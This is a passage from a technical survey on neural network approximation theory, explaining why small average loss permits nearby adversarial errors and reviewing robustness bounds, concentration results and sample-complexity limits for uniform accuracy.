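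The theorem is still useful when the distributions are fixed before the network is chosen. Any finite list of distributions satisfies the compactness condition, even if some are point masses. The theorem therefore covers an adversary who publishes a list of a million attack distributions before anyone chooses the network, and a population of users who make rare requests more often than expected. It does not cover an adversary who examines the finished network and then picks its worst input, as attackers do in the literature on adversarial examples, because the family of distributions would have to include a response to every network in the class.

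### Size, data and training

The existence theorems in this section do not give a formula for the number of units needed for a given target and tolerance. Hornik's result holds "provided only that sufficiently many hidden units are available". The number of units is also an unreliable measure of complexity when the activation can be chosen freely. Leshno and colleagues remark that there is a continuous activation with which a single unit can approximate any continuous function of one variable on any interval. That unit's weights would contain all the information about the target, so they would have to be extraordinarily precise.

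These results also take the target as given at every input, whereas a learner has only a finite list of examples. Fitting the list is a different and in one respect easier task. Hutter notes that for any continuous non-polynomial activation, a network with $T$ hidden units can pass exactly through $T$ data points with distinct inputs, with no constraint on its values in between. Classifying the points takes far fewer units. Using a 1988 result of Baum, he calculates that 360 threshold units are enough to classify all 70,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits perfectly, assuming that the images are in general position, which an arbitrarily small random change to the pixels ensures. The same number is enough if the labels are assigned at random, so a network can classify the sample perfectly without having learnt anything about digits.

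Finally, the theorems do not cover training. Leshno and colleagues state that their paper does not concern learning, and Hornik warns that equally universal activations may perform very differently on a particular learning problem. Hutter notes that being able to represent a function is necessary but not sufficient for learning it. For example, no training procedure could have brought the quadratic network's average squared loss on $x^3$ below 0.023. A universal class has no such lower limit, but the theorems do not determine which of its many accurate functions a training run will reach.

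## Why a small average loss allows large errors next to every input

Even a huge error adds little to the average loss if it affects few inputs. Those few inputs can still be spread so evenly that every other input is close to one of them. A network with 300 ReLU units is enough to show this.

### From one spike to a hundred

The target is again 0 everywhere between 0 and 1, and inputs are uniform on that interval. The three-unit spike $g$ had height 1 and a base of 0.02. If its base is $w$, its slope is $2/w$ and its average squared loss is $w/3$, because the square of a straight ramp from 0 to 1 averages 1/3. Narrowing the spike therefore shrinks the average loss toward zero but leaves the largest error at 1.

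A single narrow spike puts only the inputs near its tip close to a large error. But 100 spikes of base 0.00001 can be spaced evenly, with tips at 0.005, 0.015, 0.025 and so on up to 0.995. Every input is then within 0.005 of a tip, where the error is 1, and the average squared loss is about 0.00033.

| Approximation of the zero target | Slope | Average squared loss | Worst-case squared loss, perturbations up to 0.005 |
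|---|---|---|---|
| One spike, base 0.02 | 100 | 0.0067 | 0.017 |
| One spike, base 0.00001 | 200,000 | 0.0000033 | 0.010 |
| 100 spikes, base 0.00001 | 200,000 | 0.00033 | 1 |

The function with 100 spikes has a twentieth of the average loss of the function with a single wide spike, but its worst-case loss is the largest possible for errors of this height. Only one input in a thousand lies on a spike, so a test set of 1,000 random inputs has about a 37% chance of missing every spike. Thresholding the function at 1/2 gives a classifier with an error rate of 0.05%, yet every input is within 0.005 of one it mislabels.

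The network needs no more units when it has more inputs, because the spikes can depend on the first coordinate alone. They become thin parallel ridges on a square and thin slabs in higher dimensions, but 300 units are still enough. With isolated bumps instead, it would take more than 12,000 to put a peak within 0.005 of every point of the unit square, and the number grows exponentially with the dimension. In an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, a slab can be reached by changing one pixel by at most 0.005, slightly more than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

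### The same construction for any target

We derived the general version ourselves, and it is not a theorem from the literature. Let $f$ be a continuous target on the cube $[0,1]^d$, and assume that the first coordinate of the input has a probability density of at most $C$. Then for every tolerance $\varepsilon$, perturbation size $r$ and error size $M$, there is a ReLU network with $L^2$ error at most $\varepsilon$ such that every input has a point within distance $r$ where the network's error is at least $M$.

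To build it, start with a network that is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $f$ at every point, which exists by the theorem of Leshno and colleagues. Let $K$ be the smallest whole number that is at least $1/(2r)$, and add $K$ spikes of height $H=M+\varepsilon$ and base $w$, equally spaced along the first coordinate. As long as the spikes do not overlap, their average square is at most $CKH^2w/3$. Choosing

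$$w\le\frac{3\varepsilon^2}{4CKH^2}$$

keeps the $L^2$ size of the spikes below $\varepsilon/2$, so the total $L^2$ error is at most $\varepsilon$. At each tip, the original network can cancel at most $\varepsilon/2$ of the height, which leaves an error larger than $M$. The additions cost $3K$ units, and their slope grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$ as the tolerance shrinks.

The assumption on the density is needed only for the formula for $w$. If some values of the first coordinate have positive probability, there are at most countably many, so the tips of the spikes can avoid them. The construction then still works with slightly more spikes, provided they are narrow enough. In image files with 256 brightness levels, spikes between two levels add nothing to the loss, but an attacker who can submit only valid files cannot reach them either. For targets with jumps that satisfy $|f|\le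 B$, the construction also clips the accurate network to the range from $-B$ to $B$, which ReLU units can do exactly, and uses spikes taller than $M+2B$.

So for each target, a universal class of ReLU networks contains both well-behaved approximations and approximations with large errors next to every input, and both can satisfy the same bound on the average loss. Whether training ever produces the second kind is a separate question. The derivation uses very steep functions, but in high dimension the problem can remain even when such functions are ruled out.

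### One half-space of errors in 3,072 dimensions

Suppose that an input consists of 3,072 independent standard normal numbers, as many as there are colour values in a 32-by-32 image. Its length is then close to $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$, and two random inputs are about 78 apart. Suppose also that a classifier errs exactly when the first number exceeds 2.33, which happens for 1% of inputs. The first number of a typical input is near 0, so the input's distance from the region of errors is about 2.33, or 4% of its length.

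The half-space can also face a direction that combines all 3,072 coordinates equally. A move of length 2.33 straight towards it then changes each coordinate by only 0.042 standard deviations, but the changes add up because each one brings the input closer to the half-space. A random change of the same length typically moves the input only about 0.04 towards or away from the half-space. Random noise can therefore be harmless even when a chosen perturbation of the same size causes an error.

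No other arrangement of the errors keeps them farther away. Write $E_r$ for the set of points within distance $r$ of an error set $E$, and $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that

$$P(E_r)\ge\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(P(E))+r\big),$$

with equality for half-spaces. If $P(E)$ is 1%, at least half of all inputs are within 2.33 of an error and at least 99% are within 4.65. A lower error rate helps surprisingly little:

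| Error rate | Greatest possible median distance to an error | As a share of typical input length |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.2% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 8.6% |
| 1 in a trillion | 7.03 | 12.7% |

Only a classifier with an error probability of exactly zero escapes the inequality.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues looked for this effect in trained networks in their 2018 paper *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, often cited as *Adversarial Spheres*. Half of their inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions and half on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere each input lies on. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones.

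They then searched for mistakes by taking gradient steps that raised the loss. After every step, they rescaled the point to its original length so its correct label stayed the same. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

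On the unit sphere, the average distance from a point to an error set covering a share $\mu$ of the surface is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt n$, which again gives 4% for $\mu=1\%$ and $n=3072$. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance to the nearest error was close to this limit. One network made no mistakes on 10 million random points from the inner sphere, which puts its error rate there below about 3 in 10 million. Errors that rare could have been at least 0.22 away on average, but this network's were slightly closer.

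A simpler network in the same study shows how a classifier can be so accurate and still have errors nearby. With quadratic units, its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2=1,$$

where the $z_i$ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The network is free of errors exactly when every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2\approx0.59$ and 1. After training on a million examples, at least 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside that range, yet the network again classified 20 million random points correctly.

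The errors in the coefficients cancel on typical inputs. Suppose that half of the coefficients are 1.2 and half are 0.4, so that all 500 are wrong. A random point spreads its squared length almost evenly over the axes, so the sum is near the average coefficient, 0.8, on the inner sphere and near 1.35 on the outer one. Both are on the correct side of 1, and a random point is misclassified less than once in $10^{15}$ draws. A point on the inner sphere reaches the threshold for an error when three quarters of its squared length is on the axes with coefficient 1.2, since $0.75\times1.2+0.25\times0.4=1$. A typical point has to move only 0.26 to get there.

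Errors on the spheres are avoidable. A classifier that compares the input's length with 1.15 gets every point right, and no perturbation shorter than 0.15 changes its answer. With unlimited training data, the quadratic network of Gilmer and colleagues also reached an error-free solution. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) reports that its method gives a near-perfect classifier from a modest amount of data, even under attack. The method uses the fact that two random points on a sphere of radius $R$ are almost always about $R\sqrt2$ apart. The theorem shows only that if a classifier errs on a small share of the sphere, those errors are close to most points.

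### Classes that fill the cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed the condition that the classifier makes errors and put one on the data instead. In their setting the inputs of class $c$ have a density of at most $U_c$ on the unit cube, and the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class. A random member of the class is then either misclassified already or within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ of a point with a different predicted label, with probability at least

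$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

The printed theorem has $2\pi$ in the exponent. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrected it from the proof. The argument has two steps. First, the part of the cube with other labels has a volume of at least 1/2, so an isoperimetric inequality for the cube limits the volume of points farther than $\varepsilon$ from that part to the fraction in the formula. Second, the density is at most $U_c$, so the probability that an input is one of those points is at most $U_c$ times their volume.

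If two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, $U_c$ is 2 and the bound at $\varepsilon=1$ is 98.6%. The bound does not depend on the dimension $n$, but the cube's diagonal grows as $\sqrt n$, so a distance of 1 becomes smaller relative to the cube as $n$ increases. In 3,072 dimensions the diagonal is about 55. A companion theorem for attacks that change a few pixel values by any amount gives a bound of 99.7% when 150 of the 3,072 values can change. The results on the cube are much weaker for attacks that change every pixel slightly, and Shafahi and colleagues note that one can construct sets that nearly match these weaker bounds.

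The theorem holds for every classifier, including the true labelling rule, under which nearby points with another label really do belong to another class. For classes this spread out, the bound therefore shows that the classes themselves come close together. Some of the "adversarial examples" may then be inputs whose correct answer has changed, which the worst-case loss assumes does not happen. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish three definitions of an adversarial example that people often confuse: the perturbation (1) changes the prediction, (2) leads to a prediction that is wrong for the perturbed input, or (3) leads to a prediction that differs from the original input's correct label. The three coincide when the classifier is right about the original input and the perturbation does not change the correct label. The work on spheres uses the second definition, under which a perfect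 classifier has no adversarial examples, and the theorem for the cube uses the third.

The bound is also extremely sensitive to $U_c$. In 3,072 dimensions, a class spread evenly over a box with sides of 0.9 has $U_c=0.9^{-3072}$, or about $10^{140}$, which makes the bound negative even at $\varepsilon=10$. A negative lower bound on a probability gives no information, so it does not show whether such a class is safe.

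Shafahi and colleagues used the dependence on density to separate the effect of dimension from that of the data. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a $b\times b$ block of identical pixels. They proved that the best achievable robustness, measured in Euclidean distance, grows by exactly the factor $b$. The Euclidean norm of each image grows by the same factor, so the extra dimensions make no fundamental difference. Ordinarily trained networks still became easier to fool on the larger digits, which they attribute to weak training. They also compared digits at 56 by 56 pixels, with 3,136 dimensions, to the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, with 3,072. Classifiers for the photographs were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to photographs varying more within each class and so having a lower $U_c$.

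### How spread out real images are

People recognize most images correctly despite small changes to the pixels, so at least one fairly robust classifier exists. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) shows that such a classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a small part of the input space. Suppose that inputs lie in the unit ball of $\mathbb{R}^n$ and that a classifier is correct under every perturbation of length up to $\varepsilon$ for all but a share $\delta$ of inputs. Then, for at least one class, a share of at least $1-\delta$ of its inputs lies in a set whose volume is at most a constant times $e^{-n\varepsilon}$.

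The reason is geometric. Let $A$ be the region with a given label and $S$ the part of it that no perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can leave. Everything within $\varepsilon$ of $S$ lies in $A$, so the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, with $B$ for the unit ball, gives

$$\mathrm{vol}(A)^{1/n}\ge\mathrm{vol}(S)^{1/n}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{vol}(B)^{1/n}.$$

Because $A$ is part of $B$, we have $\mathrm{vol}(S)\le(1-\varepsilon)^n\,\mathrm{vol}(A)\le e^{-n\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{vol}(A)$. In high dimensions, a set can have a tiny fraction of a ball's volume and still be almost as wide as the ball. For example, in 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.99 has about $4\times10^{-14}$ of the volume of the unit ball.

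Small volume alone is not enough for robustness, since two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues show that a robust classifier exists if each class sits almost entirely on its own set and few of its inputs come within $2\varepsilon$ of the other classes' sets. This classifier assigns to each class everything within $\varepsilon$ of that class's set. In one of their examples, the first class lies on a unit sphere within 0.1 of a fixed point $p$, with all distances from $p$ up to 0.1 equally likely, and the second class is uniform on the rest of the sphere. The first class's density is infinite at $p$, so the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, which requires a bounded density, does not apply. A flat cut at distance 0.1 from $p$ separates the classes, and a perturbation of 0.01 can push a tenth of the first class across the cut and, in high dimension, almost none of the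 second.

Whether photographs resemble this example is an empirical question. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, looked for error sets that contain a given share of the images in a dataset but have few other images nearby. Against perturbations that change every pixel by a limited amount, they drew boxes around dense clusters of images and put the errors outside the boxes. On CIFAR-10 they found a set that holds 5.94% of the test images and grows to only 18.13% when every pixel may change by 8/255. They then matched the error rate to that of the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues:

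| Dataset and allowed change per pixel | | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Constructed error set | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| | Trained network | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Constructed error set | 14.22% | 29.21% |
| | Trained network | 12.70% | 52.96% |

On MNIST the trained network was close to the constructed set, but on CIFAR-10 the gap was more than 20 percentage points, which concentration does not explain.

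The contrast with idealized data is starker for Euclidean perturbations. One error set contained 5.14% of CIFAR-10 images, and expanding it to include every point within a distance of 0.49 raised that to 5.83%. If the images filled the cube evenly, the isoperimetric inequality implies that a set of that size would grow to at least 34%. Gilmer and colleagues had earlier found a similar result on MNIST. A half-space of errors along the direction in which digits vary most contained 1% of the images and was on average 6.59 away from a random image. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3.

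These constructions show that, at least in the samples measured, image data do not force errors to lie close to inputs. Mahloujifar and colleagues searched for sets of images that a classifier could get wrong, but did not produce a classifier that makes exactly those errors. They warn that learning one may be much harder or even infeasible.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues repeated the comparison at several resolutions of the same pictures. They enclosed each class in a box aligned with its main directions of variation and expressed the volume of the box as $e^{-\lambda n}$. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average $\lambda$ was 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. The 0.80 figure is more reliable, because at the higher resolution they had barely more images than dimensions, even after adding altered copies. But even 0.80 is far too large for the density bound to be informative.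 That would require $\lambda$ to be at most roughly $\pi$ times the mean squared change per pixel, which was about $10^{-4}$ or less in their attacks.

Attacks nevertheless became easier as the resolution rose. Fooling a classifier built on the image encoder CLIP for 90% of the seed pictures took a mean squared change per pixel of $1.74\times10^{-6}$ at 64 by 64 pixels but only $1.73\times10^{-7}$ at 400 by 400. The total Euclidean length of the perturbation grew from about 0.15 to 0.29. If the larger pictures had merely repeated the pixels of the smaller ones, the achievable robustness would have grown 6.25-fold. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the data and their geometry or the network architecture.

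### Errors where there are no data

The feature of images that makes robust classifiers possible also makes errors add less to the average loss. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) points out that when data lie on a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space, many directions lead off the surface, and a classifier can be correct on the surface and wrong just beside it.

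Suppose that one corner pixel, $x_2$, is black in every image the distribution can produce, so that $x_2=0$. Adding a single ReLU unit, $200\max(0,x_2)$, to an accurate network leaves the average loss unchanged but raises the output by 1 when the pixel brightens by 0.005. The 100 narrow spikes needed a slope of 200,000 to place an error of 1 that close to every input. A slope of 200 is enough here because there are no data with $x_2>0$ to avoid. When data are spread out, even rare errors must be close to most inputs. Data confined to a surface need not produce any errors, but the average loss does not depend on what the function does off that surface.

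A nearby error also has to be found before it does harm. In *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, Huang (2026) distinguishes whether an error exists near the data from whether a particular search can reach it. The function with 100 spikes is flat between them, so a gradient search has no direction to follow. Random values of the first coordinate within 0.005 of the input would hit a spike about once in a thousand attempts. In the corner-pixel example, by contrast, a search that begins by increasing the pixel's value slightly finds the slope immediately.

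### Optimizers that search for inputs

Some searches have no limit on the size of the perturbation. When a system is trained to maximize a learned reward function, the optimizer favours whatever behaviour scores highest, however rare that behaviour was in the data used to learn the function. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) measure the damage as regret, the true reward lost compared with the best available policy. They prove that a sufficiently low average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. For any fixed level of error, however, there are data distributions under which a reward function meets that level and optimizing it still leads to high regret. Similar problems remain when training penalizes departures from a reference policy. The average error needed to guarantee low regret can be very small, even in a one-step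 problem. Suppose the system chooses one of a million answers, all equally common in the training data, with true rewards between 0 and 1. If the average absolute error is $\varepsilon$, the error on any single answer is at most $10^6\varepsilon$ and the regret is at most twice that, so this bound guarantees a regret below 0.01 only if the average error is below $5\times10^{-9}$. An average error of only $2\times10^{-6}$ can lead the optimizer to pick a worthless answer, if the learned reward assigns 2 to that answer and is exact on all the others.

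## What approximation at every point secures, and what it leaves open

The spikes that a small average loss allows have a large error at their tips, so uniform approximation rules them out. Suppose that a network $\hat f$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the target $f$ at both $x$ and $x+\delta$. Stepping from $\hat f(x+\delta)$ to $f(x+\delta)$, then to $f(x)$ and finally to $\hat f(x)$, the triangle inequality gives

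$$|\hat f(x+\delta)-\hat f(x)|\le 2\varepsilon+|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|.$$

If a network is within $\varepsilon$ of its target at every point, then between any two inputs its output changes by at most $2\varepsilon$ more than the target does. Suppose a small change in a coffee's acidity moves a taster's score by at most 0.03, and the network is always within 0.01 of that score. The network's output then moves by at most 0.05, and it moves that far only if its errors before and after the change have opposite signs.

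For an $L$-Lipschitz target and perturbations of size up to $r$, the approximation's output at the perturbed input differs from the correct output at the original input by at most $\varepsilon+Lr$, which includes only one approximation error. The worst-case squared loss is therefore at most $(\varepsilon+Lr)^2$. When the target is 0 everywhere, so $L=0$, and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this bound is 0.0001, compared with a worst-case loss of 1 for the function with 100 spikes.

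A uniform approximator is therefore nearly as stable as its target, whatever its architecture or weights. Universal classes contain such approximators for every continuous target on a compact set, but this guarantee has several gaps.

### Perturbations that leave the data

The inequality requires accuracy at $x+\delta$ as well as at $x$, and a perturbation can move the input outside the set on which the network is accurate. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the flow in a heat exchanger from 102 numbers: the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid and the heat flux through the wall at 100 points. Every flux profile in their data is half a sine wave, $q(z)=q_{\max}\sin(\pi z/H)$, where $z$ is the position along a wall of length $H$, and only the height $q_{\max}$ varies. The 102 numbers therefore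 have only three degrees of freedom, and changing a single flux value gives an input unlike any in the data. A network could match the simulator on every half-sine profile and still give an arbitrary output when one flux value is changed.

A weighted average of these sine profiles is another sine profile, so a dented profile lies outside the convex hull of the training data, the set of all weighted averages of training inputs. Roy and colleagues state that their altered inputs stay within the hull, but this can't be right for a dented profile.

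In principle, the remedy is to approximate the target on a larger set that includes every point within $r$ of the data. If the original set is compact, so is the larger one, and the universality theorems apply to it. But the target must also be defined at the added points. A simulator can compute the flow for a dented profile, and people can label most slightly altered photographs. Where nobody knows the correct output, many continuous extensions of the target fit the data equally well, and only some are stable.

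### Accurate values with wrong slopes

Uniform approximation does not control slopes. Adding the ripple $\varepsilon\sin(x/\varepsilon^2)$ to a smooth target changes its values by at most $\varepsilon$ but adds slopes of up to $1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the ripple is $0.01\sin(10{,}000x)$ and its steepest slope is 100. Halving $\varepsilon$ halves the maximum error and doubles the ripple's steepest slope, so approximations can get steeper as they get more accurate.

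However steep the ripple is, it cannot move the output by more than 0.02, but its steepness makes a certificate based on the Lipschitz constant overly conservative. Suppose the target's scores are 1-Lipschitz, the ripple affects one score, and the approximator has a margin of 1 at some input. With $L\approx100$, the formula $\text{margin}/(\sqrt2L)$ certifies a radius of only 0.007. Yet the target's margin there is at least 0.98, and the approximator's prediction cannot change until that margin falls to 0.02, which takes a perturbation of at least $0.96/\sqrt2\approx0.68$. Certifying this larger radius requires knowing the target's Lipschitz constant and the uniform error.

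Wrong slopes cause direct harm in tasks that use the slope itself, such as gradient-based design or control. Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White showed in 1990 that networks can approximate a smooth function and its derivatives together. Gallant and White published a related result in 1992, according to *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026). *Deep backward schemes for high-dimensional nonlinear PDEs* (2019) states the theorem without Hornik's condition that the activation be bounded. That version is too broad because it would include quadratic units.

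If the gradients of $\hat f$ and $f$ differ by at most $\eta$ throughout a convex set, their difference is $\eta$-Lipschitz there, and

$$|\hat f(x+\delta)-\hat f(x)|\le(L+\eta)\,\|\delta\|.$$

This bound goes to zero with the perturbation, unlike $2\varepsilon+L\|\delta\|$. With $L=1$, $\eta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, a perturbation of 0.005 moves the output by at most 0.0055, whereas uniform accuracy alone allows 0.025. ReLU networks have kinks, but they can closely approximate the target's slopes everywhere else. With one input, if the target's second derivative is at most $M$ in absolute value, a broken line through points spaced $h$ apart on the target's graph has slopes within $Mh$ of the target's.

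The theorem on derivatives does not carry over fully to inputs that are themselves functions, such as a temperature field. Networks for such inputs commonly begin by compressing the function to $N$ numbers with a linear map. Some changes to the function leave all $N$ numbers the same, so the network does not respond to them. If the target returns its input unchanged, it responds to those changes in full, and the network's derivative is off by at least 1 in such a direction, however large $N$ is. de Feo (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Nonlinear Operators and Their Derivatives*, proves that approximation fails in this sense if one measures the derivative's error over all directions of unit length, but succeeds if one considers only a compact set of directions or averages over directions. Neither of these successful cases covers an adversary who may choose any direction.

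### Labels near the boundary

A class label of 0 or 1 is a target with jumps, and on a connected set every continuous approximation has a uniform error of at least 1/2, as the ramp did. With a threshold on a continuous score, the uniform bound holds for the score, but a small error in the score can still flip the label. If the target score $f$ is $L$-Lipschitz and the threshold is 1/2, the network's label at $x+\delta$ is sure to match the target's label at $x$ only where

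$$|f(x)-\tfrac12|>\varepsilon+Lr.$$

Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the score is a straight line of slope $s$ passing through 1/2 at $x=1/2$. The unsafe band extends $r+\varepsilon/s$ on either side of $x=1/2$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $r=0.02$, it contains 6% of inputs if $s=1$ and 24% if $s=0.1$. Within $r$ of the boundary, the perturbation can move the input into the other class, so a changed label may well be correct. The remaining $\varepsilon/s$ comes from the approximation and is widest where the score is nearly flat.

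Adding the ripple makes the problem worse, because $x+0.01\sin(10{,}000x)$ stays within 0.01 of the score $x$ but crosses the threshold about 60 times between 0.49 and 0.51. From almost anywhere in that band, a perturbation of 0.0007 can change the predicted label. These problems can be avoided if there is a gap between the classes, because a continuous score can then change from 0 to 1 within that gap.

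### Targets that are themselves sensitive

The triangle inequality also limits how stable an accurate network can be:

$$|\hat f(x+\delta)-\hat f(x)|\ge|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|-2\varepsilon.$$

Roy and colleagues present a related theorem as an impossibility result for neural operators, networks that map functions to functions. They assume that near some input the network's outputs are within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones and its partial derivatives are within a constant times $\varepsilon$. Let $s$ be the magnitude of the change in the true output per unit change in the most influential input. Changing that input by $b$ then moves the prediction by at least $bs$, minus a term proportional to $b\varepsilon$ and another of order $b^2$. The $b\varepsilon$ term vanishes as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, so a better approximation does not lower the bound, and they conclude that accurate approximation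 implies vulnerability.

The lower bound above gives the same conclusion without assuming anything about derivatives, and it shows that the network is copying the target. If $f(x)=10x$, raising $x$ by 0.1 should raise the output by 1, so a network that does this is correct. The change would be an error only if the correct output had stayed the same.

In the scenario of Roy and colleagues, an attacker falsifies a sensor reading while the plant stays the same, so the network's prediction is wrong for the plant. An exact simulator given the same false reading would also be wrong. The danger comes from trusting the sensor, so a more accurate network would not remove it, but a second sensor might.

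They tested four network designs trained on 1,236 simulations, with relative errors of 1.3% to 1.5% on 310 others. The attack replaced up to $k$ of the 102 inputs with values within one standard deviation of the training mean. It used differential evolution, a gradient-free search that mutates and recombines candidate solutions. An attack succeeded if it changed the network's output by more than 30% relative to its prediction for the unaltered input.

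| Network | Success with 1 altered input | 3 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% |
| NOMAD | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% |
| POD-DeepONet | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% |
| S-DeepONet | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% |

Random replacements succeeded in at most 8.7% of test cases, with 50 attempts per case. The attack therefore depends on search, as attacks on image classifiers do. However, the replacements can be large, such as raising the inlet speed from 4.0 to 4.77 metres per second when the full range in the data is 4.0 to 5.0.

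For every design except S-DeepONet, all successful attacks on a single input changed the inlet speed or temperature, both of which affect the true flow. Roy and colleagues did not compare the predictions with new simulations at the changed inputs, so they would count an attack as successful even if the network correctly predicted the new flow. All the successful one-input attacks also passed a check for statistically unusual outputs, as one would expect if the networks were predicting ordinary flows at another speed or temperature.

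The three-input attacks on S-DeepONet are harder to explain as the network copying the simulator's derivatives. S-DeepONet processes the flux profile point by point, and the attacks concentrated on the last three points, where the sine wave is close to zero but the search could only insert values of at least 6,285 watts per square metre. POD-DeepONet is about as accurate on the test data, yet it hardly responds to individual flux values. The two networks cannot both have copied the simulator's derivatives, so at least one of them violates the theorem's assumption. The data have only three degrees of freedom, so they cannot be used to determine which one. The most likely explanation for these attacks is the lack of data away from the sine profiles.

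Roy and colleagues also say the largest errors under attack are 25 to 42 times the ordinary error, but the two errors seem to be measured on different scales. Pressure in the data ranges only from 98,450 to 102,380 pascals, so the reported pressure changes of 51% to 73% can hardly be in pascals. They make sense for outputs rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, as in training. On that scale, the validation mean squared error of 0.012 to 0.014 means a typical error of about 0.11, which is at least 11% of the output's size. The attacks still had large effects, but the increase over the ordinary error is probably much smaller than 25-fold.

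### How many samples uniform accuracy takes

Using the inequality requires knowing that the uniform error is small, but samples reveal the error only at the sampled points. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, trained a network on 1,000 random samples of $\log(\sin(50x)+2)+\sin(5x)$. The network's average absolute error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, nearly 70 times as much.

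Their main theorem concerns targets that are themselves ReLU networks, with $d$ inputs, $L$ layers of width up to $3d$ and bounded weights. Any algorithm that recovers every such target to uniform accuracy $\varepsilon$ from $m$ point values needs

$$m\ge\Big(\frac{\Omega}{32d}\Big)^d\varepsilon^{-d},$$

where $\Omega$ depends on the architecture and the bound on the weights. Halving the tolerance therefore multiplies this minimum by $2^d$, or 32,768 for 15 inputs. If no weight exceeds $c$ in size and $\varepsilon=1/1024$, the bound becomes

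$$m\ge2^d\,c^{dL}\,(3d)^{d(L-2)}.$$

For $d=15$, $c=2$ and $L=7$, that is about $10^{160}$ samples, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A network of this size has only 11,116 weights and biases.

The proof divides the input cube into more than $m$ cells, so at least one contains no sample. The class includes a network that has a bump inside that cell and is zero outside it. This network and the zero function agree at every sample, so the algorithm returns the same answer for both and is wrong by at least half the bump's height for one of them. Choosing the sample points adaptively or at random does not help, because with enough cells, at least half contain no sample however the points are chosen.

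Much of the number $10^{160}$ comes from how steep the targets may be. If every weight is 2 and every bias is 0, the network's slope along each input is about $10^{12}$. But restricting the slopes does not remove the exponential growth. Even if we know that the target is stable, meaning that its output changes by no more than the largest change in a single coordinate, guaranteeing an error below 0.01 still takes at least $50^{15}$, or about $3\times10^{25}$, samples. This is because the 15-dimensional cube divides into $50^{15}$ cells with sides of 0.02, and any cell without a sample could contain a bump or a dip of height 0.01.

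Berner and colleagues also prove an upper bound that grows as $\varepsilon^{-d}$, so the exponent is correct for this class of networks, though the constants in the two bounds differ. For mean squared error, the number of samples needs to grow only polynomially with $d$, because a bump in one of a vast number of cells hardly affects the average. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) had already shown that algorithms based on samples cannot match the uniform approximation rates that networks achieve in theory. If depth is unlimited, such algorithms cannot guarantee any positive rate over the whole class of functions that networks approximate well.

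These are worst-case results, so a particular target may be much easier to learn. In experiments with one and three inputs, Berner and colleagues trained networks to imitate other networks with randomly chosen weights. In one example with 100 samples, the largest error was 0.0027, about eleven times the average error, because the target had spikes that the samples missed. Prior knowledge can also greatly reduce the number of samples needed. For instance, if the target is known to be a polynomial in one variable of degree below $m$, then $m$ samples determine it exactly.

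In *Robustness and Accuracy of Deep Learning Algorithms*, Berner and Grohs describe the bounds as the number of samples needed to prevent all adversarial examples on the whole domain. Most applications don't need to prevent them everywhere, since the inputs within $r$ of real data may fill only a small part of the cube. A model can be wrong outside that part and still be robust around every input that occurs.

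The result also depends on ReLU's ability to produce functions that are exactly zero in one region and non-zero in another. Tanh networks are analytic, which means that such a function can vanish on an open region only if it vanishes everywhere. Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*, use this property to prove that far fewer samples can be enough. For a fixed architecture with $P$ parameters, almost any choice of $2P+1$ sample points $x_i$ gives

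$$\max_x|\hat f(x)-f(x)|\le\frac1\kappa\,\max_i|\hat f(x_i)-f(x_i)|$$

for some $\kappa>0$. Here the maximum on the left is over a compact set of inputs, and both functions are networks with parameters in a compact set that excludes degenerate cases such as duplicate units. A tanh network with 11,116 parameters would thus need only 22,233 samples.

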